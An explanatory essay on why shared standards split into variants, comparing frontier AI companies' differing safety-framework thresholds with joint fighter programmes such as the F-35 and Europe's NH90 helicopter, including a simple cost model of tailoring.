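# How Shared AI Safety Standards Split into National and Company Variants

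## What a shared standard is for, and how variants arise

A shared standard is a specification, test method or set of duties that several parties agree to use. The parties may be air forces buying one aircraft, regulators supervising banks or companies building AI. Many of them later replace the shared text or design with variants, which are versions that each suit one party. With enough variants, they lose the benefits they wanted from a shared standard. The same thing is now happening to safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

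Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each report that a new model stayed below the company's own threshold for dangerous cyberattack skills. These reports wouldn't show that the two models are about equally safe in this respect, because the companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's April 2025 policy bases its threshold on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy bases its threshold on the extra harm to expect from the model's help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the published thresholds and found that the same capability can cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. The tests also differ. In biology, only Anthropic runs trials that measure how much a model helps experts with dangerous work, and outsiders cannot replicate them. Two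 reports of "below the threshold" may therefore describe different things measured by different tests, and outsiders often can't verify either report.

### Standards, safety frameworks and thresholds

Some standards specify a design, such as the shape of a plug. Others specify a method of measurement or a duty, such as reporting accidents within a set number of days. An AI company's safety framework is narrower. It is the company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards the results trigger. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists four usual components. One is risk identification, where the company explains how its systems could lead to catastrophe and which scenarios concern it most.

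Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. If a company's tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company must add protections, such as tighter security around the model or restricted access, before going further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that setting thresholds in advance lets developers, deployers and regulators deal with a hazard before it materialises.

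AI companies had their own safety thresholds before they had a common pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework with its own thresholds in 2023. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024 and asked each company to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, but did not fix a common level. Companies that use similar wording may still apply different rules. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) looked at how companies define dangerous "uplift", the help a model gives to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Every threshold describes the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each developer has to judge for itself how much that is.

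Commonality, the share of a product or standard that is the same across its variants, is hard to quantify. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine company policies, but its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* calls each policy unique. Counting shared headings would show much more commonality among these policies than counting identical tests, so a percentage means little unless readers know what was counted.

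Parties can protect the shared part of a standard by marking off a common core that no party may change alone. They can also require each party to declare its departures from the shared text. A declared departure, called a deviation, does less damage than an undeclared one because the other parties at least know which results they can no longer compare.

### What the parties get from commonality

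The most obvious benefit of a shared standard is comparable results, and a recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how much these depend on common test material. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* to propose perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text kept out of its training data; lower is better. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's models went from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and then below 0.8. But OpenAI measured this on its own internal code, and Pachocki concedes that developers test on different datasets and train on different mixtures of data. Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in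 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with his company's results for pretraining loss, which is essentially the same quantity. Both companies' curves fall over time, but nobody can tell from them which company is ahead unless both measure on the same text.

A shared standard also spreads the cost of testing. If ten companies each design and validate a test for the same danger, they pay for the design work ten times. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each been setting up in-house methods. The article gives no cost figures, so any estimate of the possible saving is a guess. Anterola and colleagues list an example of sharing, a virology test that two outside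 organisations built and that both OpenAI and Anthropic use.

Parties can pool what they learn from incidents, too. A fault that one airline finds in an aircraft matters directly to every other airline flying the same type, and much less to an airline flying something else. AI has the beginnings of a common record. The AI Incident Tracker, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists among its references, sorts more than 1,400 incidents under shared categories. Sorting incidents is a long way from passing on a repair that works in someone else's system, so this is thin evidence for the benefit. A better indication of what companies could learn from each other comes from Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, who graded the frameworks with five co-authors. A company that took over every leading practice of its peers would score 51%, almost three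 times the median. (That is a score for the written policy. It doesn't measure how many accidents the practices prevent.)

The remaining benefit concerns competition. Safeguards take time and restrict what a company can sell, so a company with a laxer threshold can release sooner. If outsiders can't tell a lax threshold from a strict one, the lax company's reputation doesn't suffer either, and Anterola and colleagues argue that its rivals then come under pressure to match it. They point out that the companies more or less acknowledge this. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind writes that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and OpenAI considers other developers' behaviour when it assesses the risk of its own models. These statements show that the companies see the pressure, but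 not that any of them has lowered a threshold because of it.

A standard relieves this pressure only among the parties that follow it. In November 2026, Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a declaration in Paris whose signatories agree to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the governments of the United States and China had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta. A signatory worried about being undercut by Google still has that worry after signing. The companies also don't want to give up competition in general. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a starting point for shared safety standards, also credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

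### Four arrangements that people often confuse

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses "harmonisation", "overlap" and "interoperability" interchangeably to mean simplifying a crowded field of rules. That is fine for a survey, but it hides practical differences in how much freedom each arrangement leaves the parties and what benefits it brings.

Identical rules leave the parties that adopt them the least freedom. A sheet of A4 paper measures 210 by 297 millimetres in every country, so a printer in one country can use paper made in another. Parties that can accept identical rules get comparable results and reusable tests without further work.

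A common floor is a minimum requirement that parties may exceed. The United States, for example, has a federal minimum wage, and individual states may set a higher one. A floor limits undercutting, but parties can still differ above it in ways that prevent comparison. Anterola and colleagues therefore want both a floor and a shared measurement procedure, and they reserve the word "harmonisation" for the combination. The word ordinarily covers any attempt to bring different requirements closer together, whether through identical text, a common floor or a common way of measuring. "Harmonised standard" has a separate technical meaning in European Union law. It is a standard that the European Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

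Under mutual recognition, each party keeps its own procedure and accepts the other's test results or certificates. A driver with a French licence, for example, may drive in Germany without taking the German test. This avoids a lot of duplicate testing, but each side has to trust the other's examiners. If one side is lenient, the other may end up accepting people who would have failed its own test. AI law had little mutual recognition in late 2025. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes the EU and Colorado as sorting AI systems into different risk classes, and warns of certification schemes multiplying without mutual recognition agreements or an official table of equivalent provisions.

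Interoperability is the ability of different systems or rules to work together without being identical. Hamin and Hanson (2024) give the example of two messaging apps that can exchange messages even if they look different, cost different amounts and store data differently. A successful example in AI is the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and databases, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also adopted. But interoperability does not set a minimum level of safety, so two companies can both use the protocol and still disagree completely about which models are too dangerous to release.

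### A simple model of tailoring

Parties can give up these benefits of a common standard without being careless or acting in bad faith. A small model is enough to show how decisions that are each sensible on their own can add up to a result that nobody wants.

Suppose *n* parties share a standard. A party that makes its own variant gains *g*, because the variant fits its products, laws or suppliers better. Each variant also makes results harder to compare and tests harder to reuse, so every party, including the one that made it, loses *c*. A party that considers only its own gains and losses will make a variant whenever *g* is greater than *c*. But the parties together lose *nc* from each variant, so the group is worse off whenever *g* is less than *nc*. When *g* lies between *c* and *nc*, every party has a reason to make a variant, but all of them would be better off if none did.

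If there are ten parties, with *g* = 3 and *c* = 1, and only one tailors the standard, that party gains 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. Each of the other nine loses 1. If all ten tailor it, each gains 3 and loses 10, for a net loss of 7.

| Parties that tailor | Result for each party that tailors | Result for each party that does not | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
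| 1 | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −21 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | −28 |
| 10 | −7 | – | −70 |

Part of the problem is that the first parties to tailor the standard benefit from doing so. With three variants in use, their makers only break even, and from the fourth variant on, even the parties that tailored are worse off than they were under the common standard. By then, no party can improve its position by going back alone. When all ten have variants, a party that gives up its own loses a gain of 3 and avoids a loss of only 1, so its total falls from −7 to −9. Game theorists call this a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

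The more parties there are, the wider the range of *g* in which tailoring hurts the group. With *c* = 1, that range is 1 to 2 for two parties and 1 to 10 for ten. If *g* is above *nc*, the group is better off with the variants. At *g* = 12, for example, each of the ten parties ends up 2 ahead, so insisting on a common standard would be a mistake.

The model assumes that the parties are equal, that the harms from each variant add up, and that no one bargains. None of these assumptions holds exactly. A party with a large home market may gain far more from its variant than a small party would from its own, and hardly notice the harm, in which case the small parties bear the effects of a decision they had no part in. The harms may also not add up, since later variants do little further damage if the first has already ruined the only shared test.

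Allowing the parties to bargain changes the model's result the most. In the example, a lone variant gives its maker a gain of 2 and the other nine parties a combined loss of 9. They could pay the maker 3 to drop it, and everyone would be better off. The parties could strike such a bargain through contracts, penalties or votes in a standards body, but each depends on their being able to see who has departed from the standard. The model also leaves out anyone who isn't a party, which is a serious omission for AI safety because much of the harm from a weak threshold would fall on the public. The values 3 and 1 are only for illustration, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure *g* and *c* precisely for a safety framework.

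### The work of translating between variants

One part of *c* is easier to count, namely the work of translating between variants to compare their results. To put OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues had to convert evidence about capability into expected harm per year, separately for each way of releasing a model. They describe their input values as illustrative.

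Comparing every pair of *n* variants takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten variants. If the parties have a common core, each variant needs only one translation, into the terms of the core, so ten variants need ten translations. With three variants, both methods take three steps, so a small group may not notice the advantage of a common core. Without a core, adding an eleventh variant takes ten new comparisons, and rewriting one of ten existing variants means redoing nine. With a core, either change takes one translation.

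This is also a reason to doubt that the model's *c* is constant. If each variant must be compared with every other, the second adds one comparison and the tenth adds nine, so a group that judges the burden of variation by its first few variants will underestimate the burden of later ones.

A common core has its own limits as a way to compare variants. The comparison takes two translations, and each can introduce an error. The core also covers only what the variants share, so if one company sets a threshold for a danger and another sets none, that threshold has no counterpart to be compared with.

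## Joint fighter aircraft from the F-111 to the F-35

The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps use fighters for different jobs, but since the 1960s the Pentagon and Congress have repeatedly pressed them to share a design. Sharing should save money, because the services pay for development once and a longer production run makes each aircraft cheaper. Several of these programmes set a numerical target for commonality, and enough time has passed to see how far they missed it.

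The fullest account is *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (Lorell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2013), which the research institute RAND wrote at the Air Force's request. It reviews 11 joint fighter programmes from 1962 to 1996. In eight of them, a partner withdrew or the work stopped very early, almost always because the services disagreed about performance and design.

### Programmes that began with a goal of 100% commonality

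The F-111 came out of an early-1960s programme to build one aircraft for every participating service. In calculating the savings, Pentagon analysts apparently assumed that the aircraft would be identical and that meeting two sets of requirements would add no cost. The design soon split into an F-111A for the Air Force and an F-111B for the Navy. To keep the two similar, each service had to accept design penalties for the other's sake. Four years into development, the Navy withdrew because it was unhappy with the aircraft's growing weight and cost and with the prototype's performance, and it started work on its own fighter, the F-14. Records from the time are patchy, but RAND estimates that the F-111's development cost more than doubled, compared with the 30 to 40% growth then normal for a major military programme.

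The A-7 was meant to attack ground targets close to friendly troops, a job the F-111's designers had given up on early. The Navy developed the A-7 alone. The Secretary of Defense then made the Air Force buy it too, but allowed changes to suit Air Force needs. The goal was again 100% commonality, but the later Air Force and Navy versions had 30 to 40% in common in production. The services don't seem to have pooled spare parts or repair depots, so they probably saved little on upkeep even from the parts that stayed the same.

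In the 1970s, Congress required the Navy to buy a carrier version of whichever prototype won the Air Combat Fighter competition, the YF-16 or the YF-17. The YF-16 won and became the Air Force's F-16. The Navy argued that neither prototype met its requirements and developed the losing YF-17 into the F/A-18, so the two services ended up with unrelated designs.

The Air Force obeyed the order to buy a common aircraft, the A-7, but still ended up with its own version because the order left it free to change the design. The Seoul commitments similarly leave AI companies free to set their own thresholds.

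### Why a carrier aircraft weighs more

Much of the disagreement has a physical cause. A carrier aircraft takes off by catapult and lands hard on a short deck, so it needs a stronger frame and landing gear than one that uses a runway. Across the 11 programmes, RAND found that adapting an Air Force design to share as much as possible with a carrier version nearly always added roughly 2,000 to 3,000 pounds (900 to 1,400 kilograms) of empty weight. The Navy also needs aircraft that land slowly, give the pilot a good forward view with the nose high, and fit the ship's lifts. The Marine Corps wants aircraft that can take off from short strips and land vertically, which limits weight even more and requires more engine thrust and a more complex propulsion system.

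Designers can either keep the extra structure in the Air Force's version, which then carries about a tonne of metal needed only for carrier landings, or remove it, which leaves the two versions with less in common. At least ten of the 11 programmes started from a design for one service and planned to modify it for the second, which postponed that choice until the first service had decided what it wanted.

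In the simple model of tailoring, the gain *g* from a carrier version is very large, because the Navy can't use a fighter that can't land on its ships. That gain may well have exceeded the combined loss to all the services. If so, the Navy was right to want its own version, and the mistake was budgeting as if it wouldn't need one.

I don't think AI companies have as good an excuse. Physics doesn't force OpenAI and Google DeepMind to define a dangerous cyberattack skill differently. A test that one company needs may take the other time and money, but it doesn't weigh down the other's model the way one service's requirements can weigh down another's aircraft. But the military services also had a common superior, which AI companies lack. Congress and the Secretary of Defense could order the services to share, and they still diverged.

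### Cost growth in joint and single-service programmes

No one has built the same fighter both jointly and separately, so RAND compared cost growth instead. It measured how much the estimated cost of developing and buying each aircraft rose in the nine years after full-scale development began, adjusting for inflation and changes in the number ordered. The F-35 was the only fully joint fighter to have reached production, so RAND added other military aircraft, for a total of four joint and four single-service programmes. Its technical appendixes give the results for each programme.

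| Aircraft | Type | Programme | Cost growth after nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18E/F | Fighter | Single-service | −2% |
| F-22 | Fighter | Single-service | 21% |
| C-17 | Transport | Single-service | 30% |
| T-45 | Carrier trainer | Single-service | 47% |
| T-6 | Trainer | Joint | 40% |
| V-22 | Tilt-rotor | Joint | 56% |
| F-35 | Fighter | Joint | 68% |
| E-8 | Radar aircraft | Joint | 97% |

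Costs grew by an average of 24% in the single-service programmes and 65% in the joint ones. That alone doesn't show that joint aircraft cost more, because a joint programme starts from a lower estimate. RAND therefore calculated the most that sharing could save.

Suppose two services want equal numbers of an identical aircraft. If they work separately, they spend 100 in total, 20 on development and 80 on production. If they share, they develop the aircraft once, which saves 50% of the 20. They also build twice as many aircraft on one line. RAND assumes a typical learning rate for fighters, at which doubling the number built lowers the average cost by 13%, so they save 13% of the 80. The total saving is

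0.50 × 0.20 + 0.13 × 0.80 = 0.204, or 20.4%.

The joint programme therefore starts at a cost of 79.6, compared with 100 for the two separate programmes. After nine years of average growth, the joint programme costs 79.6 × 1.65, or about 131, and the separate programmes cost 100 × 1.24, or 124, which makes the joint programme 6% more expensive.

This result is fragile because the gap in growth rates changes from year to year. Using RAND's averages for year seven, the joint programme is slightly cheaper, but using those for year eight, it is about 9% more expensive. RAND concludes only that the two approaches cost essentially the same to develop and buy.

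Eight programmes is also a very small sample. The E-8 has the highest cost growth, which RAND measured on just ten aircraft, and it had no variants. The Army and Air Force put both sets of requirements into a single design that the Air Force operates. If I leave the E-8 out, the joint average falls to about 55% and the joint programme is no longer more expensive (123 against 124). The T-45 has the highest cost growth among the single-service aircraft, and RAND notes that it resembled a joint programme because the Navy was adapting a British land-based trainer for carriers. If I leave out both aircraft, the joint programme is 6% more expensive (123 against 116).

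RAND checked whether cuts in orders had biased its comparison. The Pentagon had cut its orders for the single-service aircraft much more deeply, so their cost growth figures mostly cover early production, and costs tend to overrun more later in a production run. When RAND measured the joint programmes over a similarly early period of production, the difference in cost growth shrank from 41 percentage points to 37. By my calculation, that would reduce the joint programme's penalty from 6% to a little under 4%.

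The sum also combines the savings of an ideal programme with the overruns of real ones. Two services that wanted the same aircraft might have smaller overruns, and services with different needs would never save the full 20.4%. I think the data support the claim that joint programmes failed to deliver the savings they promised, but not that they are much more expensive in general.

RAND calculated that a joint programme would have to save 10.3% on operation and support, including fuel, repairs and spare parts, to make up for its extra cost growth. It estimated from Air Force records of how fighter upkeep varies with fleet size that even two services with identical aircraft and fully shared depots would save at most 2.9%. The 10.3% is as uncertain as the growth figures it is based on, and RAND's range runs from a required saving of 15.4% to a case where the joint programme could spend 5.1%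 more and still break even.

### The F-35 and its cousin parts

The F-35 was a more careful attempt. It replaced plans for three quite different aircraft. The Air Force wanted a cheap, light fighter, the Navy a larger long-range one with two seats and two engines, and the Marine Corps a supersonic successor to its Harrier jump jet. The officials in charge knew about the earlier failures. They set up a joint office, traded cost against performance from 1995 to 2000, and allowed a separate version for each service from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2016) describes the result as three versions built from a common airframe and engine core. The target was 80% commonality.

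When full-scale development of the F-35 began in 2001, its versions shared about 45 to 70% of their airframes, measured by structural weight. By July 2008 the range was about 27 to 43%. Weight growth in the vertical-landing version and other design changes had made the airframes less alike.

These percentages depend heavily on how analysts count "cousin parts", which are similar but not identical across the versions. The F-35 programme office and the manufacturer treated a cousin part as 82% common, while the Pentagon's cost analysts treated it as 25% common. Suppose that, by weight, 30% of an airframe is identical to another version's, 50% is cousin parts and 20% is unique. The programme office would call this airframe 71% common (30 + 0.82 × 50), and the cost analysts about 43% (30 + 0.25 × 50).

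RAND used the stricter count for the figures above, and says the looser one would give higher percentages and a similar decline. Which count is better depends on the purpose. Two brackets of almost the same shape may share most of their design work, but a mechanic can't swap one for the other. AI safety frameworks also have many cousin parts, such as the cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

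Later figures for the F-35 are lower still. In early 2016 the head of the programme, Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, said that planners had expected 70% commonality and got 20 to 25%, "almost like three separate production lines". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *All For One and All for All*, he explained that the services had been reluctant to compromise. The Air Force demanded an aircraft that could turn at nine times the force of gravity, the Marine Corps wanted vertical takeoff, and the Navy needed larger, folding wings. The article does not state how the 20 to 25% was measured, so it may not represent a further fall from the 2008 airframe figures.

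A congressional committee took up Bogdan's figure the same year and called the F-35 "in essence three separate aircraft programs." It said that managing by consensus had led to aircraft that did not fully meet their users' needs, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The manufacturer's Fort Worth plant was still building all three versions on one line. Asked whether separate lines would now make more sense, Bogdan said he first wanted to see whether a Japanese line building only the Air Force version would be more efficient, according to the magazine's *split the line*.

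### Would three separate fighters have cost less?

To answer this, RAND had to estimate what three separate aircraft would have cost. For development, it accepted the programme office's estimate that three separate efforts would cost 67% more than the joint one. For production, it gave each hypothetical aircraft the same first-unit cost and learning rate as the matching F-35 version, but removed the savings from building the other versions alongside it. It then applied the cost growth of the F-22, a single-service fighter. The results below are in billions of 2002 dollars and assume the same number of aircraft throughout.

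| Estimate | Development | Production | Operation and support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35, 2001 | 30.2 | 145.1 | 151.9 | 327.3 |
| Three separate fighters, 2001 | 51.8 | 180.5 | 158.2 | 390.6 |
| F-35, 2010 | 46.2 | 262.3 | 487.4 | 795.9 |
| Three separate fighters, 2010 | 68.0 | 211.2 | 201.8 or 300.3 | 481.0 or 579.6 |

In 2001, the F-35 looked 16% cheaper over its whole life than separate fighters. Nine years later, it looked 65% more expensive, or 37% more expensive if the separate fighters' upkeep costs grew as much as the F-22's had after 14 years.

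According to the 2001 figures, sharing would have cut the production cost of each Navy aircraft by 28% and each Marine Corps aircraft by 25%, but each Air Force aircraft by only 13%. The Air Force planned to buy 1,763 of the 2,852 aircraft, so it would have had a long production run anyway. The service with the largest order therefore had the least to lose from building its own aircraft, which is a problem for any shared standard with one dominant member.

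The 65% is weak evidence about commonality, though. Operation and support account for about nine-tenths of the gap. RAND doesn't know why the estimate for them more than tripled, but it thinks many of the probable reasons have nothing to do with sharing a design. For development and production alone, it estimates that the F-35 is only about 10% more expensive than separate fighters, or 7% if their costs are assumed to grow at the average rate of all four single-service programmes. RAND made several assumptions in the F-35's favour, including that a fighter designed for a single service would be no lighter or cheaper to build. A second method, which estimated production costs from weight, gave similar results. But both methods compare a real programme with hypothetical aircraft, which might have had problems of their own.

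The data also end in 2011. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aperture* (2014) reported that the programme office had since cut its estimate of the F-35's lifetime cost by 22%, to $857 billion. As a rough check, I took 22% off RAND's F-35 total, which leaves about $621 billion. That would make the F-35 either 29% or 7% more expensive than the separate fighters, depending on which upkeep figure I use for them. Mark Lorell, who led the study, told the magazine that the F-35 probably still wouldn't break even.

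The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tracked the costs since then. In 2012 it reported that the estimate for developing and buying the aircraft had risen 42% in five years to $395.7 billion, and that the cost per aircraft had doubled since development began. This agrees with RAND's finding of steep early growth. The growth then slowed, and GAO later reported that the estimate had fallen since 2014. In 2023 the estimate was $20.5 billion, or about 5%, above the 2012 figure.

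The most recent numbers point both ways. Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon now expects to spend about $536.3 billion on acquiring the aircraft, $51 billion more than before, while the lifetime total has dropped below $2 trillion. In 2024 GAO had put that total at over $2 trillion. Most of it is still upkeep, which GAO (2026) gives as $1.6 trillion up to 2088. (None of these figures is in RAND's 2002 dollars, so they can't go into the table above.)

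Readiness is poor as well. In June 2026 only one in four F-35s could perform all its missions, and the Air Force version did nearly twice as well as the other two, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. Programme officials blame this on an early decision to put buying jets first, not on the variants. More cost data on the F-35 won't settle whether three separate fighters would have been cheaper, because those fighters were never built. My guess is that the sharing saved little or nothing, but I'm much less confident in any particular percentage.

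### Sharing components instead of airframes

According to Bogdan, the cockpits, the displays and the way the aircraft handle did stay common, so a pilot who has learned to fly one version can easily switch to another. A count of shared airframe parts misses this benefit. The original goal was nearly 100% commonality for the avionics (the aircraft's electronics), the software and the core of the engine. In its 2013 study, RAND saw signs that commonality might decline there too, but thought it was too early to tell. The Air Force and Navy versions still seem to have much the same engine, since GAO's 2023 report uses one diagram for both. The Marine Corps version needs an additional fan, driven by a shaft from the engine, to land vertically.

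Lorell drew on this history in RAND's *Where Commonality Can Work in a Sixth-Gen Fighter* (2015) to advise the services to develop engines, avionics and other subsystems together but put them into separate airframes, each designed for one service. The stricter 2013 study recommended that the Pentagon avoid joint fighters unless the services had identical and stable requirements, partly because a fault that grounds one type of aircraft would not ground an entire mixed fleet.

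The idea of sharing only components was older than the F-35. In the early 1990s the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended considering two airframes that shared an engine, weapons and an avionics architecture. The programme that became the F-35 began with this approach. By the mid-1990s, budgets were tight and a shared airframe was expected to save more money, so the Pentagon moved to one airframe with 70 to 90% commonality and added the Marine Corps's requirements. Lorell warned that the same temptation would arise in the next programme.

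His commentary cites only "initial analysis" for the savings from shared components and gives no figures. A rule of thumb in RAND's technical appendixes allows a rough estimate. It splits a fighter's production cost about evenly between airframe, engine and avionics, so if two services used the same engine and avionics, the shared parts would make up about two-thirds of the production cost. If all three parts get cheaper with volume at the same rate, the services would keep about 9 of the 13 percentage points that a fully common aircraft would save. The Air Force's version also wouldn't have to carry the Navy's landing gear. The services would save less on development than with one aircraft, because they'd have to design two airframes.

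AI companies already share a few components in this way, such as the virology test that OpenAI and Anthropic both use. Unlike a shared engine, a shared test is of limited use if each company decides for itself what score indicates too much danger.

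## The NH90 helicopter and Europe's shared tanker fleet

Unlike the American services that shared fighters, European governments that buy weapons together have no common superior, so each can hold out for its own version. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands planned two versions of the NH90, a military helicopter, but by 2015 one customer counted 23. In contrast, the Multinational Multi Role Tanker Transport (MRTT) Fleet, a pool of aircraft that refuel others in flight and carry passengers and cargo, has grown from two member countries to eight and still has one version.

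### From two versions to 23

NHIndustries (NHI), a consortium of companies from the four countries, has run the NH90 programme since 1992. It planned a transport helicopter for armies and a frigate helicopter for navies. In mid-1998, before signing a production contract, the governments asked for up to 13 variants, Julian Moxon reported in *Flight International*. Under a scheme called "kits on option", each country would choose equipment packages to suit its needs and budget. France and Germany wanted prices for a "naval utility" version, which for France meant a ship-based helicopter with the army version's troop seats and rear ramp. Germany and Italy were discussing a combat search-and-rescue helicopter, and Germany also wanted a VIP transport for its air force.

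The US Navy wanted its own fighter because a land-based one couldn't operate from its ships, but the NH90 governments mainly wanted to save money. A country that leaves out equipment it doesn't need pays less for each helicopter, and it sees that saving as soon as it signs. The costs of certifying an extra version, stocking parts for it and upgrading it come years later and fall partly on the other customers.

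The governments, which negotiated through NATO's helicopter management agency, NAHEMA, could have agreed to keep to two versions, and NHI could have declined to offer more. But NHI told Moxon that a modular approach would let customers cut costs and would open up more export sales, so it had a commercial reason to agree. NAHEMA was acting for the governments that wanted the changes. Heuninckx (2008), in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, writes that national administrations have been unwilling to hand decisions to such agencies and prefer to direct them closely. If that was also true of NAHEMA, it could hardly have overruled the governments.

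In September 2015, Rear Admiral Terry Dalton, who was in charge of helicopters at the Australian Defence Organisation, told a London conference that NHI had developed 23 distinct variants for 13 nations. "You just can't afford to make every customer happy," he said, according to 50SKYSHADES's *DSEI*. Dalton blamed NHI for the number of variants, although Australia had its own, the MRH90.

Neither count comes with a definition of a variant. Shephard Media's *NHI's NH90*, updated in 2026, still describes the helicopter as having two variants, one for land and one for sea. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the number depends on what one counts as the same, as with the F-35's cousin parts. Several of Dalton's 23 could share an airframe and differ only in their equipment.

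Production volumes give a rough idea of how few helicopters there are of each variant. In 1998 NHI expected to build up to 647 helicopters, or more than 300 of each version if split equally between the two. By March 2023, 14 customers had ordered 597, according to Jennings in *Airbus to take lessons from NH90 retrofits*. An equal split among 23 variants would give about 26 of each. The real shares are unequal, and the order and variant counts come from different years, but some variants must exist in very small numbers.

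### Demands for a share of the work

In joint purchases, European governments often also require that their own companies receive work worth as much as the government pays in, a principle called *juste retour* (fair return). A country that pays a fifth of the cost expects a fifth of the work, even if a company elsewhere could do it more cheaply.

Heuninckx cites estimates that this can add 33 to 100% to a programme's cost. The range is wide partly because governments apply the principle in different ways. In the strictest form, each country must get its share of the development work and, separately, of the production work, which can require several production lines. A looser form balances the shares over the whole programme. OCCAR, the European armaments agency where Heuninckx worked, uses an even looser form, balancing work against payments across all its programmes over their whole lives.

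Countries outside the founding group also wanted work from the NH90. Australia had its helicopters assembled in Brisbane from complete sections that Eurocopter, one of NHI's owners, supplied from Europe. The government expected 37% of the contract's value, or A$1.1 billion, to go to Australian industry, but by 2014 spending was on course to fall well short of that.

Sharing out work doesn't require variants, since countries can divide the production of an identical aircraft. But countries often demand both, and both reduce what they save. Britain's National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) found that restrictive work-sharing and complex management had raised the cost of cooperation. It also found that national "customisation" of designs, along with different ways of operating and maintaining equipment, had left little room for shared support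 once the equipment was in service. Heuninckx, relying on a presentation he gave in 2006, puts the possible saving from common support at up to 15% of support costs, far more than RAND's estimate of at most 2.9% for American fighters.

### Late certification, retrofits and slow repairs

Australia's purchase is the best documented. In 2002 its defence department decided to reduce the number of helicopter types and use one type for several army and navy jobs. In 2004 the department recommended the American Black Hawk, but the government chose the NH90 for strategic and other reasons and ordered 12. The government ordered 34 more in 2006 and received a 47th in a later settlement.

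The Australian National Audit Office's *Multi-Role Helicopter Program* examined progress up to April 2014. The MRH90 had received its military type certificate in April 2013, 53 months late. None of the 11 operational milestones set by the army and navy was complete. The guns, cabin seats and cargo hook all needed redesigning. The department had approved many temporary and permanent waivers to accept helicopters that fell short of the contract, and the first 13 had to go back for an extensive retrofit. Meanwhile, the army had to keep its old Black Hawks flying, which cost an extra A$311 million.

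The auditors traced these problems mainly to Australia's own decisions between 2002 and 2006. The department had defined its requirements poorly, had not properly checked how finished the design was, and had signed contracts that gave it little protection. In their overall conclusion, the auditors noted that parts of the design needed continuing modification for the helicopter to do several jobs, so some of Australia's trouble came from asking too much of a single type. They did not mention there how many versions other countries had ordered.

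Retrofits caused trouble in other countries too. NHI delivered many helicopters in an interim configuration and later took them back to upgrade them to the final one. Jennings reports that almost every customer was worried about poor availability, largely because helicopters were away for these lengthy upgrades. An executive of Airbus Helicopters, which owns part of NHI, conceded in 2023 that the company had to learn from the retrofits. FlightGlobal reported that in October 2024 just under 100 helicopters, most of them Italian, were still waiting to be upgraded, although the workshops had roughly doubled their output to about 20 a year.

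A country with both interim and final helicopters has to maintain two configurations, even if it ordered only one. A single international version wouldn't have prevented this, because NHI would still have delivered it unfinished, but it would probably have made the retrofits quicker, since the workshops could have repeated the same job.

Repairs were also slow. Dalton complained that some European components took three times as long as promised to come back, and that parts could sit at suppliers "for months and months". NHI's president, Axel Aloccio, told FlightGlobal in 2024 that NHI and its suppliers had misjudged how many parts customers would need. Airbus had been overhauling 30 to 35 tail rotor gearboxes a year, which was too few, and had since raised that to about 70. The earlier capacity would have been too low even if all the customers had flown the same version.

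### Norway and Australia give up their fleets

Norway ordered 14 naval NH90s in 2001 for delivery by the end of 2008. When it terminated the contract in June 2022, it had received only eight that were fully operational. The Norwegian Armed Forces' *Norway terminates its contract for the NH90* reports that the fleet had recently flown about 700 hours a year, when Norway needed 3,900. A review had concluded that even much more money wouldn't make the helicopters good enough. The officials who announced the decision complained about delays and performance and didn't mention variants.

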